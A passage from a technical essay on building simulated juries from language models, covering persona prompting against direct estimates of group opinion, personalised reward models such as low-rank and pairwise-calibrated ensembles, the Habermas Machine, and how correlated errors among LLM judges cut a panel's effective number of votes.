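The results look much better when the model isn't asked to play a persona. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the answers with real ratings of 120 comments, each rated by an average of about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. People who hadn't rated the comments also estimated the same percentages.

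To see why a model can do well at this, suppose that a share *p* of a group finds a comment toxic. One member's yes-or-no answer is a poor estimate of *p*, because it is always either 0 or 1. Its average squared error is *p(1 − p)*, which is 0.24 if *p* is 60%. A model's estimate has an average squared error equal to its bias squared plus its variance, so the model beats a randomly chosen member of the group when

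*bias² + variance < p(1 − p)*

A model that always outputs 45% is off by 15 points, but its squared error is only 0.0225. It has a lower error than the person because it is consistent, even though it has less information about the comment than the person has about their own reaction.

In the experiment, a single estimate from a GPT model had a lower error than a single human estimate for all three groups. For women's ratings, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct answers. Matching so few people is a low standard if one seat on a jury can decide the verdict, because for a comment that 60% of women find toxic, the average of four women's answers is typically off by about 24 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 4)).

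Amin and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty may explain why persona prompts have had mixed results. To simulate individuals, a model has to reproduce the whole spread of opinion within a group, whereas to estimate the group's average it only has to find the centre of that spread.

Their results agree with those of Occhipinti and colleagues on where models do worse. On a second dataset, of chatbot conversations, errors generally grew as the target group became rarer or more narrowly defined, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black or Latina women. For many models, however, young men with at most a high-school education were no harder to estimate than young people in general.

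A simulated jury depends on the model knowing how groups differ about the same item. A model could estimate women's ratings quite accurately without this ability, just by recognising which comments almost everyone finds toxic. When Amin and colleagues tested estimates of the difference between men's and non-binary people's ratings of each comment, humans did significantly better than most of the models. If a model can only recognise what most people find toxic, changing the jury's composition will change its verdicts for the wrong reasons or not at all.

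Reasoning before answering often made the estimates worse. In their written reasoning, the models shifted from estimating how many people would object to applying the definition of toxicity themselves. This is a problem for juries, because jurors who judge debates usually reason before they vote. Amin and colleagues tested only toxicity and the safety of chatbot conversations, and they warn against assuming the results hold for moral or policy questions such as DACA.

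### Three ways to distort a verdict

Prompted jurors can be unfaithful in three ways, each of which distorts the verdict differently. The average view of a simulated group can be wrong, its members can vary too little, or the differences between groups can be exaggerated.

Suppose 60% of a group would side with the yes debater, but its simulated members do so only 40% of the time. Each seat the group holds then tilts the jury towards no. A developer who adds seats to strengthen an under-represented group would weaken it and make the verdict less faithful, because each new juror has the same error.

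Too little variation among simulated jurors can reverse a verdict even when the model correctly predicts which side each group favours. Suppose seven seats belong to a group that supports the DREAM Act by 60% to 40%, and five to a group that opposes it by 80% to 20%. Real jurors would cast 5.2 yes votes on average (7 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2), or about 43%, so the yes side would usually lose. If every simulated juror casts their group's most common vote, the yes side wins seven to five, because the 40% of the first group who oppose the act are no longer represented.

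There is good evidence for this kind of collapse. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly their judges spread probability over the five ratings, on a scale from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (perfectly even). Base models scored 0.919 on average and instruction-tuned models 0.274. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) describes similar clustering when simulated respondents reasoned step by step, most strongly with Llama 4. A juror that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will return that answer almost every time. Low spread on a single text isn't always a fault, though, because people sometimes agree.

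Caricature, which means exaggerating a real difference between groups or inventing one, makes the verdict too sensitive to who is on the jury. Judging by the offensiveness ratings in the table, replacing a White juror with a Black juror would change the jury's average about 1.5 times as much with prompted jurors as with real people (0.106 against 0.070, each divided by the number of seats). Replacing men with women would noticeably raise the simulated jury's average, although real women and men barely differed in their ratings.

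Caricatured jurors would also mislead anyone who looks for the smallest change of seats that reverses a verdict, as Gordon and colleagues do. A verdict can seem to depend on one seat when the real groups hardly disagree. Checking the jury's overall average may not reveal the problem, because exaggerations in opposite directions can cancel out. The developer has to compare each group's jurors with real members of that group.

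### Asking for the split instead of polling jurors

If simulated members of a group vote too much alike, one remedy is to ask each for percentages instead of a vote. Lee and colleagues tried both methods in a pilot study on American opinion surveys, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. In one version, each persona picked one answer and the researchers counted the picks. In the other, each persona stated what percentage would choose each answer, and the researchers averaged the percentages.

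Stating percentages was consistently more accurate than having personas pick single answers. With single answers, most picks often went to one option and many options received none. The pilot probably exaggerated this problem because each persona had only one attribute, such as being female, which gave the model little basis for varying its answers between personas. Lee and colleagues tested 30, 50 and 100 personas per group, and the gains largely levelled off after 30. They didn't test fewer than 30, so a much smaller number might have been enough.

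Both versions used personas, so the pilot compared two kinds of ballot and didn't show that personas are useless. Lee and colleagues came closer to testing that in their main experiments, which compared biographies with a bare instruction such as "You are Male" and again asked for percentages. They measured error as the share of responses that would have to move to another option to match the real survey. On the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, the error was 15.1% for the bare instruction, 16.0% for biographies that Claude invented, and between 16.3% and 19.2% for biographies based on film reviews, shopping records or other surveys. The bare instruction wasn't the most accurate on every survey, but detailed biographies from unrelated data rarely gave a clear advantage.

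Some biographies were in the wrong group because the model had guessed the person's sex or politics incorrectly. When Lee and colleagues assigned the biographies using people's real demographics, errors fell on every survey they tested. For biographies based on a survey about gender, for example, the error on the General Social Survey fell from 18.4% to 15.9%, which was still slightly higher than with the bare instruction.

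Biographies beat the bare instruction when they came from the same survey as the test questions. Lee and colleagues wrote the biographies from people's real demographics and 80% of the survey questions, then tested them on the remaining 20%. The average error over three runs was 13.4%, compared with 14.9% for the bare instruction, and the biographies had the lower error in every run. When the biographies drew on 60% of the questions or fewer, the two errors were nearly equal.

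Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which Meister and colleagues also found that models describe a group's distribution of opinion more accurately when asked directly than they reproduce it through role-play. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares ways of getting such a distribution from base models and from models with further training. In its role-play method, the simulated person answers in free text and another model sorts the answer into a category. That model's agreement with an expert was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so converting a juror's reasons into a vote can add errors.

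A developer who wants the distribution can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, as Occhipinti and colleagues did, or ask the model to write down percentages, as Lee and colleagues did. The two methods can disagree even about which answer is most popular, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often they do.

### What jurors are still good for

If a developer only wants to know how each group would split, it is simpler to ask the model once per group for the expected percentages and weight them by the number of seats than to poll role-played members. In the example with seven and five seats, correct estimates of 60% and 20% would give 43% support overall. The estimates could still be wrong, but they would at least include the minorities within each group.

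Individual jurors are useful when the developer wants more than a total, because they can give reasons that an outsider can compare with the debate. If a juror's reason for voting no is that DACA grants citizenship, an outsider can see the factual mistake, which an estimate of 40% support would hide. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about tracing answers. Each response in their system comes from a persona based on a particular record, so a reader can trace a dissenting vote to the evidence behind it.

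Jurors can also respond to an argument that no survey has covered. If a debater presents a new finding about wages, a juror who cares about low-paid workers might change its vote while one who cares about the rule of law doesn't. The transcript would show which premise mattered to which juror. A developer could instead ask for the expected split after the debate, but would learn little about what had changed people's minds.

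These advantages depend on the jurors' reasons being related to their votes. Wu and colleagues warn that a model given only a label such as "low agreeableness" can justify almost any rating. Lee, Amin, Occhipinti and their colleagues measured people's existing opinions and judgments, so their results don't show that a simulated juror changes its mind when a real person would. It seems sensible to treat the jurors' reasons as arguments to check, and to ask separately for an estimate of how each group would split. If a group's jurors vote seven to nothing but the direct estimate is 60–40, the developer should find out why before relying on the verdict.

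### A panel with evidence and discussion

Wu and colleagues tried to improve prompted jurors by making their personalities more varied, giving them evidence and letting them discuss. The jurors rate screenshots of user interfaces that language models have generated. Each panel has five personas from a pool of 1,000, chosen so that at least two are similar and at least two are very different. Each persona has personality traits, a thinking style, demographic details and a set of its own earlier answers about interfaces.

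The panel works in three stages:

1. Each persona rates the screenshot from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as usability and how much control it gives the user, and has to stay consistent with its earlier answers.
2. The personas see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own. The prompt makes agreeable and anxious personas easier to persuade, and tells all of them to respond only to arguments about things they care about.
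3. The system averages the revised ratings, giving more weight to personas with relevant expertise and to those who resemble the interface's likely users. The weight is proportional to *1 + 0.5e + 0.5r*, where *e* is expertise and *r* is representativeness, both between 0 and 1, so no persona can count more than twice as much as another.

Wu and colleagues compared the results with the average of five people's ratings for each of 7,000 screenshots. The judge model was Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. A single judge without a persona correlated at 0.716 with the human averages. Averaging five differently worded prompts raised the correlation to 0.789, and five personas without evidence reached 0.811. Adding evidence raised it to 0.891, and adding discussion and weighting raised it to 0.922.

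This is a large improvement, but Wu and colleagues overstate how much of it comes from evidence. They credit evidence with most of the 0.175 gap between the single judge and the panel without discussion, but it accounts for 0.080, slightly less than half. Much of the rest could come from averaging, since five reworded prompts did nearly as well as five personas without evidence. Personality labels alone seem to have added very little.

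The comparison also measures only how well the panel predicts an average. No one checked whether the personas with little technical knowledge rated interfaces as such people really do. Personas with high and low technical literacy ranked the interface-generating models rather differently on control (a rank correlation of 0.70, against 0.85 for the overall scores). Wu and colleagues present this as real disagreement between kinds of users, but without ratings from those users it could just as well be caricature. The personas' earlier answers don't settle the matter because they were synthetic too, so consistency with them makes a juror more stable but not more like a real person.

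Discussion is also riskier on contested questions. It cut the average spread of ratings within a panel by 53%, and 43% of the panels ended in complete agreement. This convergence may be welcome when predicting an average rating, but on a jury about DACA it could remove the minority votes that some jurors were included to cast.

A fairer test of a representative jury would build each juror from a real person's earlier answers, as Lee and colleagues did, then have the juror and the person read the same debate and compare their votes. The test would also have to include people who changed their minds, because otherwise a juror that only repeated the person's earlier answers would look faithful.

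## Jurors made by training: reward models for persons and viewpoints

A developer who has a record of someone's choices can train a juror on it instead of describing the person in a prompt. The juror is usually a reward model whose scores are fitted to comparisons in which the person picked one of two answers to the same question.

### From comparisons to a score

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper, connects scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores *r(A)* and *r(B)*, the probability that a person prefers A is

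*Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))*

Equal scores give each answer an even chance. If A leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and a two-point lead makes it 88%. To fit the model, a developer adjusts its parameters to make the choices that people really made as probable as possible. That means minimising this penalty, summed over all the comparisons:

*log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))*

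The penalty is close to zero when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong.

Developers normally pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single *r*. Suppose 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B. The best fit gives A a lead of about 0.85 points, which correctly implies a 70% chance that a random person prefers A. But a judge that has to pick the answer with the higher score would pick A every time.

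The formula also can't distinguish a divided population from one person who keeps wavering. If half the annotators love long answers and half hate them, the pooled model learns to be indifferent to length, a preference nobody in the data had. Freedman says pooling hides the aggregation of preferences. That aggregation implicitly follows a voting rule called the Borda count.

### Shared scales, personal weights

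Fitting a separate reward model to each person would avoid the compromise, but few people supply enough comparisons to train one. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, share most of the model between people and leave only a few numbers personal. Their method, low-rank reward modelling, has five steps:

1. An existing reward model converts each question and answer into an embedding of 4,096 numbers.
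2. A small trained layer converts the embedding into *K* scores, *V = (v₁, …, v_K)*. These scoring scales, called basis functions, are the same for everyone.
3. Each person has a weight vector *w = (w₁, …, w_K)*, and their reward for an answer is *R = wV = w₁v₁ + … + w_Kv_K*.
4. Training adjusts the basis functions and everyone's weights together, so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts each person's own choices.
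5. To add a new person, the developer freezes the basis functions and estimates only that person's *K* weights.

Suppose that in the DACA debate, one basis function measures concern for people brought to the country as children and another measures respect for immigration law. The yes side's case scores (3, 1) and the no side's case scores (1, 2). A juror with weights (0.8, 0.2) gives the yes case 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and the no case 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so it votes yes. A juror with weights (0.2, 0.8) gives them 1.4 and 1.8, so it votes no. Both jurors use the same scores and differ only in their weights. With these scores, any juror that puts more than a third of its weight on the first scale votes yes.

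In a real model, the basis functions are whatever scales best explain the choices in the training data, and the developer may not be able to tell what they measure. Bose and colleagues also require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so if one person likes a quality that another dislikes, the model needs a separate scale for the dislike. Freedman drops this restriction and allows negative weights.

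The most relevant test used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries. Bose and colleagues learned the basis functions from 643 people and then fitted weights for 643 others, with about four comparisons per person. For these new people, the model predicted 71.0% of further choices correctly, compared with 61.0% for a pooled Bradley–Terry model. Two other personalised methods did worse than the pooled model.

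That is a surprisingly large gain from four comparisons, and an independent replication would be useful. On summaries of Reddit posts, where each new person supplied 50 comparisons, the gain was between 2 and 6 points. Accuracy was much higher on a third dataset (93% or more), but its "users" were weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. This guaranteed that they satisfied the method's central assumption, which may not hold for real people.

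### Replacing old jurors

A juror fitted in 2020 will keep voting as its person did in 2020. Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment replaces the jurors without retraining the basis functions. At regular intervals, the developer recruits *N* new annotators, asks each to make some comparisons, and fits their weights. The jury consists only of those recruited in the last *ω* intervals.

How far can such a jury drift from the population it represents? Freedman describes each person by the direction of their weight vector, because doubling all of someone's weights doesn't change how they rank answers. The jury and the population are then two distributions of directions. Freedman measures the gap between them with the same earth mover's distance that Occhipinti and colleagues applied to ratings. The bound is

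*distance(jury, population) ≤ estimation + sampling + (ω − 1)δ / 2*

The estimation term is the average distance between each juror's fitted direction and the person's true one. Collecting more comparisons per person should reduce it, but adding jurors won't. The sampling term measures how badly a limited number of recruits represents the populations they came from. The last term measures staleness, and *δ* is the most the population can move in one interval. A juror recruited *j* intervals ago is at most *jδ* out of date, and the average of *j* over 0, 1, …, *ω* − 1 is (*ω* − 1)/2.

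A longer window gives the jury more members but makes them older on average. If a developer recruits 100 people a year, a five-year window gives 500 jurors and a staleness of at most 2*δ*. An eleven-year window gives 1,100 jurors but raises that limit to 5*δ*. With six basis functions, at the rate Freedman expects, the extra jurors would cut the sampling error by only about 15%. The window should be shorter when values change faster, and it can be shorter when the developer recruits more people each year.

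The sampling term overstates the likely error for any single verdict, because it requires the jury to match the population in every direction at once. On one yes-or-no question, 500 randomly drawn jurors would typically estimate the population's split to within about two percentage points (√(0.25/500)). But a small distance between the jury and the population doesn't guarantee the right winner, since even a slight error can reverse a close vote.

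More seriously, the bound covers only values that the frozen basis functions can express. If people began to judge immigration policy by a concern that none of the scales measures, new weights couldn't add it. The bound wouldn't reflect the omission either, because it represents each person by their closest approximation on the existing scales.

Freedman tested the fitting procedure on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-written weights on six moral foundations such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted jurors ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the hand-written weights in 86% to 91% of cases. This confirms that the procedure can recover weights when people behave as the model assumes, but not that real people behave that way.

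### An ensemble that matches the split

Low-rank modelling requires a record of who made each comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by training several reward models to reproduce the population's disagreements. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, models with 60% of the ensemble's weight should score A higher. The same few models have to do this for every pair of answers.

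Let *p* be the share of people who prefer A and *p̂* the weighted share of models that do. The ensemble is *ε*-pairwise calibrated if

*average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε*

over questions and pairs of answers. The data needs no names or demographic groups, but it does need several people's choices on each pair, because one person's choice reveals no split.

A small ensemble can be enough in principle. If a developer could copy the preferences of *k* randomly chosen people, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4*k*), so 25 people would bring *ε* down to 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points. Nobody can copy people's full preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so they build an approximate one in stages. The first model learns the observed vote shares, each later model learns the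 error left by the earlier models, and the procedure readjusts the weights after each addition.

They tried this with Llama 3 8B on four datasets. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single model could achieve by voting all-or-nothing. That is a weak baseline for contested questions. When 60% of people prefer A, a single all-or-nothing vote is off by at least 40 points, but one Bradley–Terry model could give a probability of 60% without any ensemble. The ensemble members also ranked new answers differently, which is better evidence that they represented distinct viewpoints, although their rankings were more alike on the Reddit summaries.

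These viewpoints may not belong to anyone. Suppose two questions each divide people evenly. The same half might say yes to both, or everyone who says yes to one might say no to the other. Either population produces the same two 50–50 splits, so the data can't show which ensemble is right. A developer therefore can't assume that a model labeled "the rule-of-law juror" stands for a real group.

The ambiguity can also change the winner when there are more than two answers. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's first choice. If all six possible orders were equally common, every pair would still split evenly, but a third of people would put B first. Halpern and colleagues accept that pairwise comparisons can't resolve this ambiguity, and that a developer would need fuller rankings.

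They also prove that extreme models can hold only a limited share of the weight, and that removing them does limited damage to calibration. The theorem guarantees very little on divisive data. In MultiPref, one of their datasets, the average majority was 63%, so even the best single model would disagree with a random annotator on about 37% of comparisons. The theorem limits extreme models to half the weight only if "extreme" means disagreeing more than three times as often as the best model. Here that would be over 100% of comparisons, so no model could count as extreme. The lack of an effective limit may be good for a jury, since a juror who usually disagrees with the population could be representing a small minority accurately.

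### Predicted votes that people could check

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, predicts how the members of a discussion group would rank possible group statements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK. Unlike most simulated juries, it represented people who were present and could reject the statement it chose.

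Each member of a group, usually of five, wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then generated candidate statements of the group's common ground. A second model, the personalised reward model, used only what each member had written to predict how that member would rank the statements. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings, and the members then ranked the leading statements themselves. They criticised the winner, and the system repeated the process with their criticisms.

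The opinions averaged 65 words, so this juror needs only a paragraph from the person it represents, with no comparisons. But Tessler and colleagues had already trained the reward model on other participants' responses. Their fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, also appeared to outperform a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro. That comparison dates from 2024, and a current model might do better with a prompt alone.

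To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and asked one person in each to write the group's statement, with a bonus for winning. These mediators had training for the task but weren't professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer on average (126 words versus 105), but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length.

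*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay about the system, attributes most of the strong endorsement to the simulated election, which consists of the predicted rankings and the voting rule. This is good evidence that predicted individual votes can be useful, though a 56–44 result doesn't show how accurate each prediction was.

Discussion through the machine also brought people's views closer together. Within a group, the larger side's lead over the smaller side on an issue grew by about eight percentage points, but it didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions. Views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause was probably mediation rather than the predicted votes. Tessler and colleagues found a similar increase in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

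Minority opinions made up 29% of the opinions on average, and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight rose after real people had objected to the first statements, a step that a fully simulated jury lacks.

The Habermas Machine also has an easier task than a jury in a debate about DACA. It can search for wording that most of the group will accept, but the jury has to choose between two opposing sides. The machine doesn't check facts, so a statement can faithfully reflect a group's mistaken beliefs. The simulated election is fair only if the machine's predictions are equally accurate for everyone. The later essay warns that language models may misjudge people who are less articulate or don't write in standard English, in which case their simulated votes might go to the wrong statement.

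### How well reward models know individuals

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify what a particular person wants. It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them, and the reward model had to pick the one that covered them. Human raters gave the answers that covered the points about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, and the others about 1.5.

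The best model, also Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area. When the researchers gave it the user's list, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the questions were clear enough to answer.

The main test gave the reward models no information about the user, so its results don't show that reward models are poor at representing individuals. A score of 76% without that information shows how often a person's wishes match what people generally want. Differences in general quality may also have raised the score. Ma and colleagues say that the two answers differed only in how well they suited the user, but raters also found the rejected answers less helpful (4.30 against 4.97 on questions about society and culture).

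Additional tests of personalisation used profiles containing up to ten of each user's earlier questions and comments. Adding a profile directly to the input made general reward models less accurate. When a separate model first converted the profile into a list of the user's likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level without a profile. The history was useful, but the reward models couldn't determine its relevance without this step.

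Models built for personalisation did no better. Without the profile text, one of them, PAL, was about as accurate as guessing, scoring close to 50% in all three subject areas. The most accurate fine-tuned model was a small, plain Bradley–Terry model that didn't use the profile text, which scored 69% to 71%.

These results suggest that a developer shouldn't expect a reward model to infer someone's values from their old messages. A few direct comparisons, or a paragraph on the question itself, are probably a safer basis for a juror. The results don't rule out low-rank jurors, though. Ma and colleagues didn't test LoRe, and because they had only one question per user, they had to replace PAL's individually fitted weights with weights predicted from the profile.

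### Choosing between training and prompting

| Juror | Data needed | Cost of another juror | Gives reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted persona | A description, perhaps with past answers | A full model run for every debate | Yes, but they may not explain the vote |
| Low-rank reward model | Many people's comparisons, then a few from each new person | A few weights to fit, then very little per verdict | No |
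| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Several people's choices on each pair, without names | Another reward model to train and run | No |
| Habermas Machine's reward model | Past participants' responses, then a paragraph from each new person | A prediction for each candidate answer | No |

The low-rank design needs by far the least computation for a large jury. Most of the computation goes into converting an answer into its basis scores, which happens once for the whole jury. With six basis functions, each juror's score then takes six multiplications, so a thousand jurors need hardly more computation than one. A thousand prompted jurors would each have to read the debate. With 32 candidate statements and five people, the Habermas Machine needs 160 predictions, one for each person and statement.

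For the DACA debate, the difficulty is still getting the right data. Bose and colleagues fitted their jurors to choices between chatbot answers and between summaries. A developer could score the two debaters' cases as if they were two chatbot answers, but weights learned from everyday chatbot conversations may be a poor guide to how someone weighs a child's interests against immigration law. Comparisons of policy arguments would be better, but people would have to make them. A prompted juror can be used immediately, but it carries the risk of stereotyping that Occhipinti and colleagues measured.

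A reward model also can't explain its vote. A developer could have a prompted juror with the same person's history write an explanation, but that juror is a different model, and its reasons might have nothing to do with the reward model's score. It would be more honest to let the prompted juror vote too and publish both votes. If they disagree, the developer has a good reason to go back and ask the person.

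## How many independent votes a panel casts

A jury of twelve prompted personas costs about twelve times as much to run as a single judge. Most of that money is wasted if the personas tend to make the same mistakes, and several studies from 2026 suggest that model judges share a large part of their mistakes. Those studies used tasks with reference answers, so they apply most directly to juries meant to reduce error, while juries meant to represent people need a different test.

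### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes more reliable as voters join, if each voter is right more often than chance and the voters make their mistakes independently. With independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy rises from 78% with three judges to 92% with eleven, and it approaches 100% as more join.

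If each judge is right less than half the time, a larger panel is less accurate. When three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time, and adding more such judges pushes the figure towards zero. Accuracy can fall below half on a question that misleads most models, even if they do well on average.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of items. Both are wrong on 9% of items if their errors are independent, but on 17% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39 (0.3² + 0.39 × 0.3 × 0.7). At a correlation of 1, they are wrong on the same items, so the second judge adds nothing.

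*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions rather than as judges. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### From correlation to effective votes

Suppose a panel has *k* judges, each judge's vote has variance *σ²*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*. The variance of the panel's average vote is

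*(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)*

The average of *n* independent votes has variance *σ²/n*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent votes would be as informative as the panel:

*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)*

This is the Kish formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish. Survey researchers use it because people from the same neighbourhood often give similar answers, so interviewing ten of them gives less information than interviewing ten people from across the country.

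Twelve jurors with an average correlation of 0.39 have 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.39) = 2.3 effective votes. At a correlation of 0.53, they have 1.8. Adding jurors with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/*ρ*, which is 2.6 in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

The formula measures how much the average vote would vary by chance, which doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Three judges might each be wrong on 30 of 100 items, with every pair sharing ten errors. If all three share the same ten, the majority is wrong on only those ten items and scores 90%. If each pair shares a different ten, the majority is wrong on 30 items and scores 70%. The correlation is 0.05 in both cases, so both panels have 2.7 effective votes.

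*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives an upper limit on the majority's error rate, and this limit rises with the correlation between judges. Other things being equal, that is a reason to prefer less correlated judges, but the actual error rate can be anywhere below the limit.

### Nine models from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, including the main one, the models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose between two hypotheses. Every item had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli counted the most common label as the right answer.

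On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The panel scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli's simulation of nine independent judges with the same error patterns predicted about 94%. On the other two datasets, the panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes and scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best judge.

Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine judges agreed on 319 items in the main dataset and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

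The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs the right answers to know which judge is best. The nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so the panel gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. But five judges already had 1.96 effective votes on average, and the last four added only 0.22.

Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason first lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94. When the nine judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, a task closer to judging a debate, they had 1.99 effective votes. Using models from different companies didn't help much either, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

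Kohli then tried to recover the missing accuracy by combining the votes in other ways. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Another weights judges by their accuracy on items with known answers. Neither recovered more than 11% of the shortfall on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, recovered 21% on the chatbot answers but did worse than a plain majority vote on another dataset.

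People seem to do better than the models, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for panels of ten. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels per item from the hundred collected, treating the annotators as interchangeable. Part of the human advantage comes from counting the most common human label as correct, which means that all nine models can be wrong about an item but the annotators can't all be. This lowers the correlation between human errors, so the estimate doesn't show that people would be twice as independent as models on a task whose correct answers don't depend on the annotators' labels.

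Under the same definition, a model's "error" on an ambiguous item may be a sensible minority reading. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Accurate judges can share more mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation among weaker judges. Their main panel had ten judges: five small open models, each used with two prompt styles. On 1,133 pairs of answers, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which gives 3.51 effective votes.

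A panel with more effective votes can be much less accurate. On a set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 and only 1.41 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. The ten small judges had 3.75 effective votes on the same pairs, but their majority was right 60.3% of the time, counting ties as errors.

The high correlation among the three strong judges may partly reflect wrong reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same mistake, and this matters most for judges that rarely err. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers had little effect on the correlation, but they tested this on the ten small judges, which made many real mistakes.

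Ten judges voting on 100 pairs cast 1,000 votes, but because the votes are correlated, they provide fewer than 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' simulated comparisons, a test that treated the votes as independent found a statistically significant difference between two systems, but a test that counted each pair once did not.

### Many personas on one model

Most prompted juries run every persona on the same model. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) provide a rough comparison in *SynthAVE*. They checked product information with 21 judges, using three prompts on each of seven models from different families. In a typical item, the judges decided whether a listing's text supported the claim that a laptop stand was silver.

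The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. All 21 judges had about 2.6 effective votes. Panels of three judges averaged 91.8% when they used three models with one prompt each, and 89.9% when they used one model with three prompts.

Since each family supplied one model, the 0.53 is the correlation between a model and itself under another prompt. If personas on one model were equally correlated, a jury of twelve would have the 1.8 effective votes worked out above. The figure is only suggestive for personas, because the three prompts all asked for the same judgment in different ways. A persona tells the model to judge by a different standard, which could make the votes differ more. But all the personas share the model's knowledge and its gaps.

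Hossain and colleagues' results are mixed. They had each of their small models judge under two prompts. On one dataset, the same model under different prompts was slightly less correlated with itself than different models were with each other, but on another it was clearly more correlated (by 0.19).

In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) wrote 31 personas, ran each on three open models, and asked which of two stories was more like a third. Eighteen personas had a method of interpretation, such as postcolonial criticism, and thirteen were ordinary people, such as a taxi driver or a football player. The average error correlation was 0.39 in the first group and 0.46 in the second.

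By the Kish formula, the eighteen personas had about 2.4 effective votes and the other thirteen about 2.0. Each persona ran on three models, so the correlation could be different on a single model. Even on one model, a majority vote of all 31 personas beat the average persona by 2.6 to 5.2 points, depending on the model. Personas with a method were less accurate individually but slightly more accurate as a group, as one would expect if their errors overlapped less.

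In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) prompted GPT-5.5 to act as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and had each persona check whether a text supported a claim. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.516, 0.645 and 0.858. At the average of 0.67, three judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. The personas read one another's arguments before their final votes, which may have increased the correlation. Rewriting the persona prompts didn't eliminate the shared errors, and 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under every version Ji tried.

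| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes of the panel | Effective votes if it had 12 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three frontier models | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
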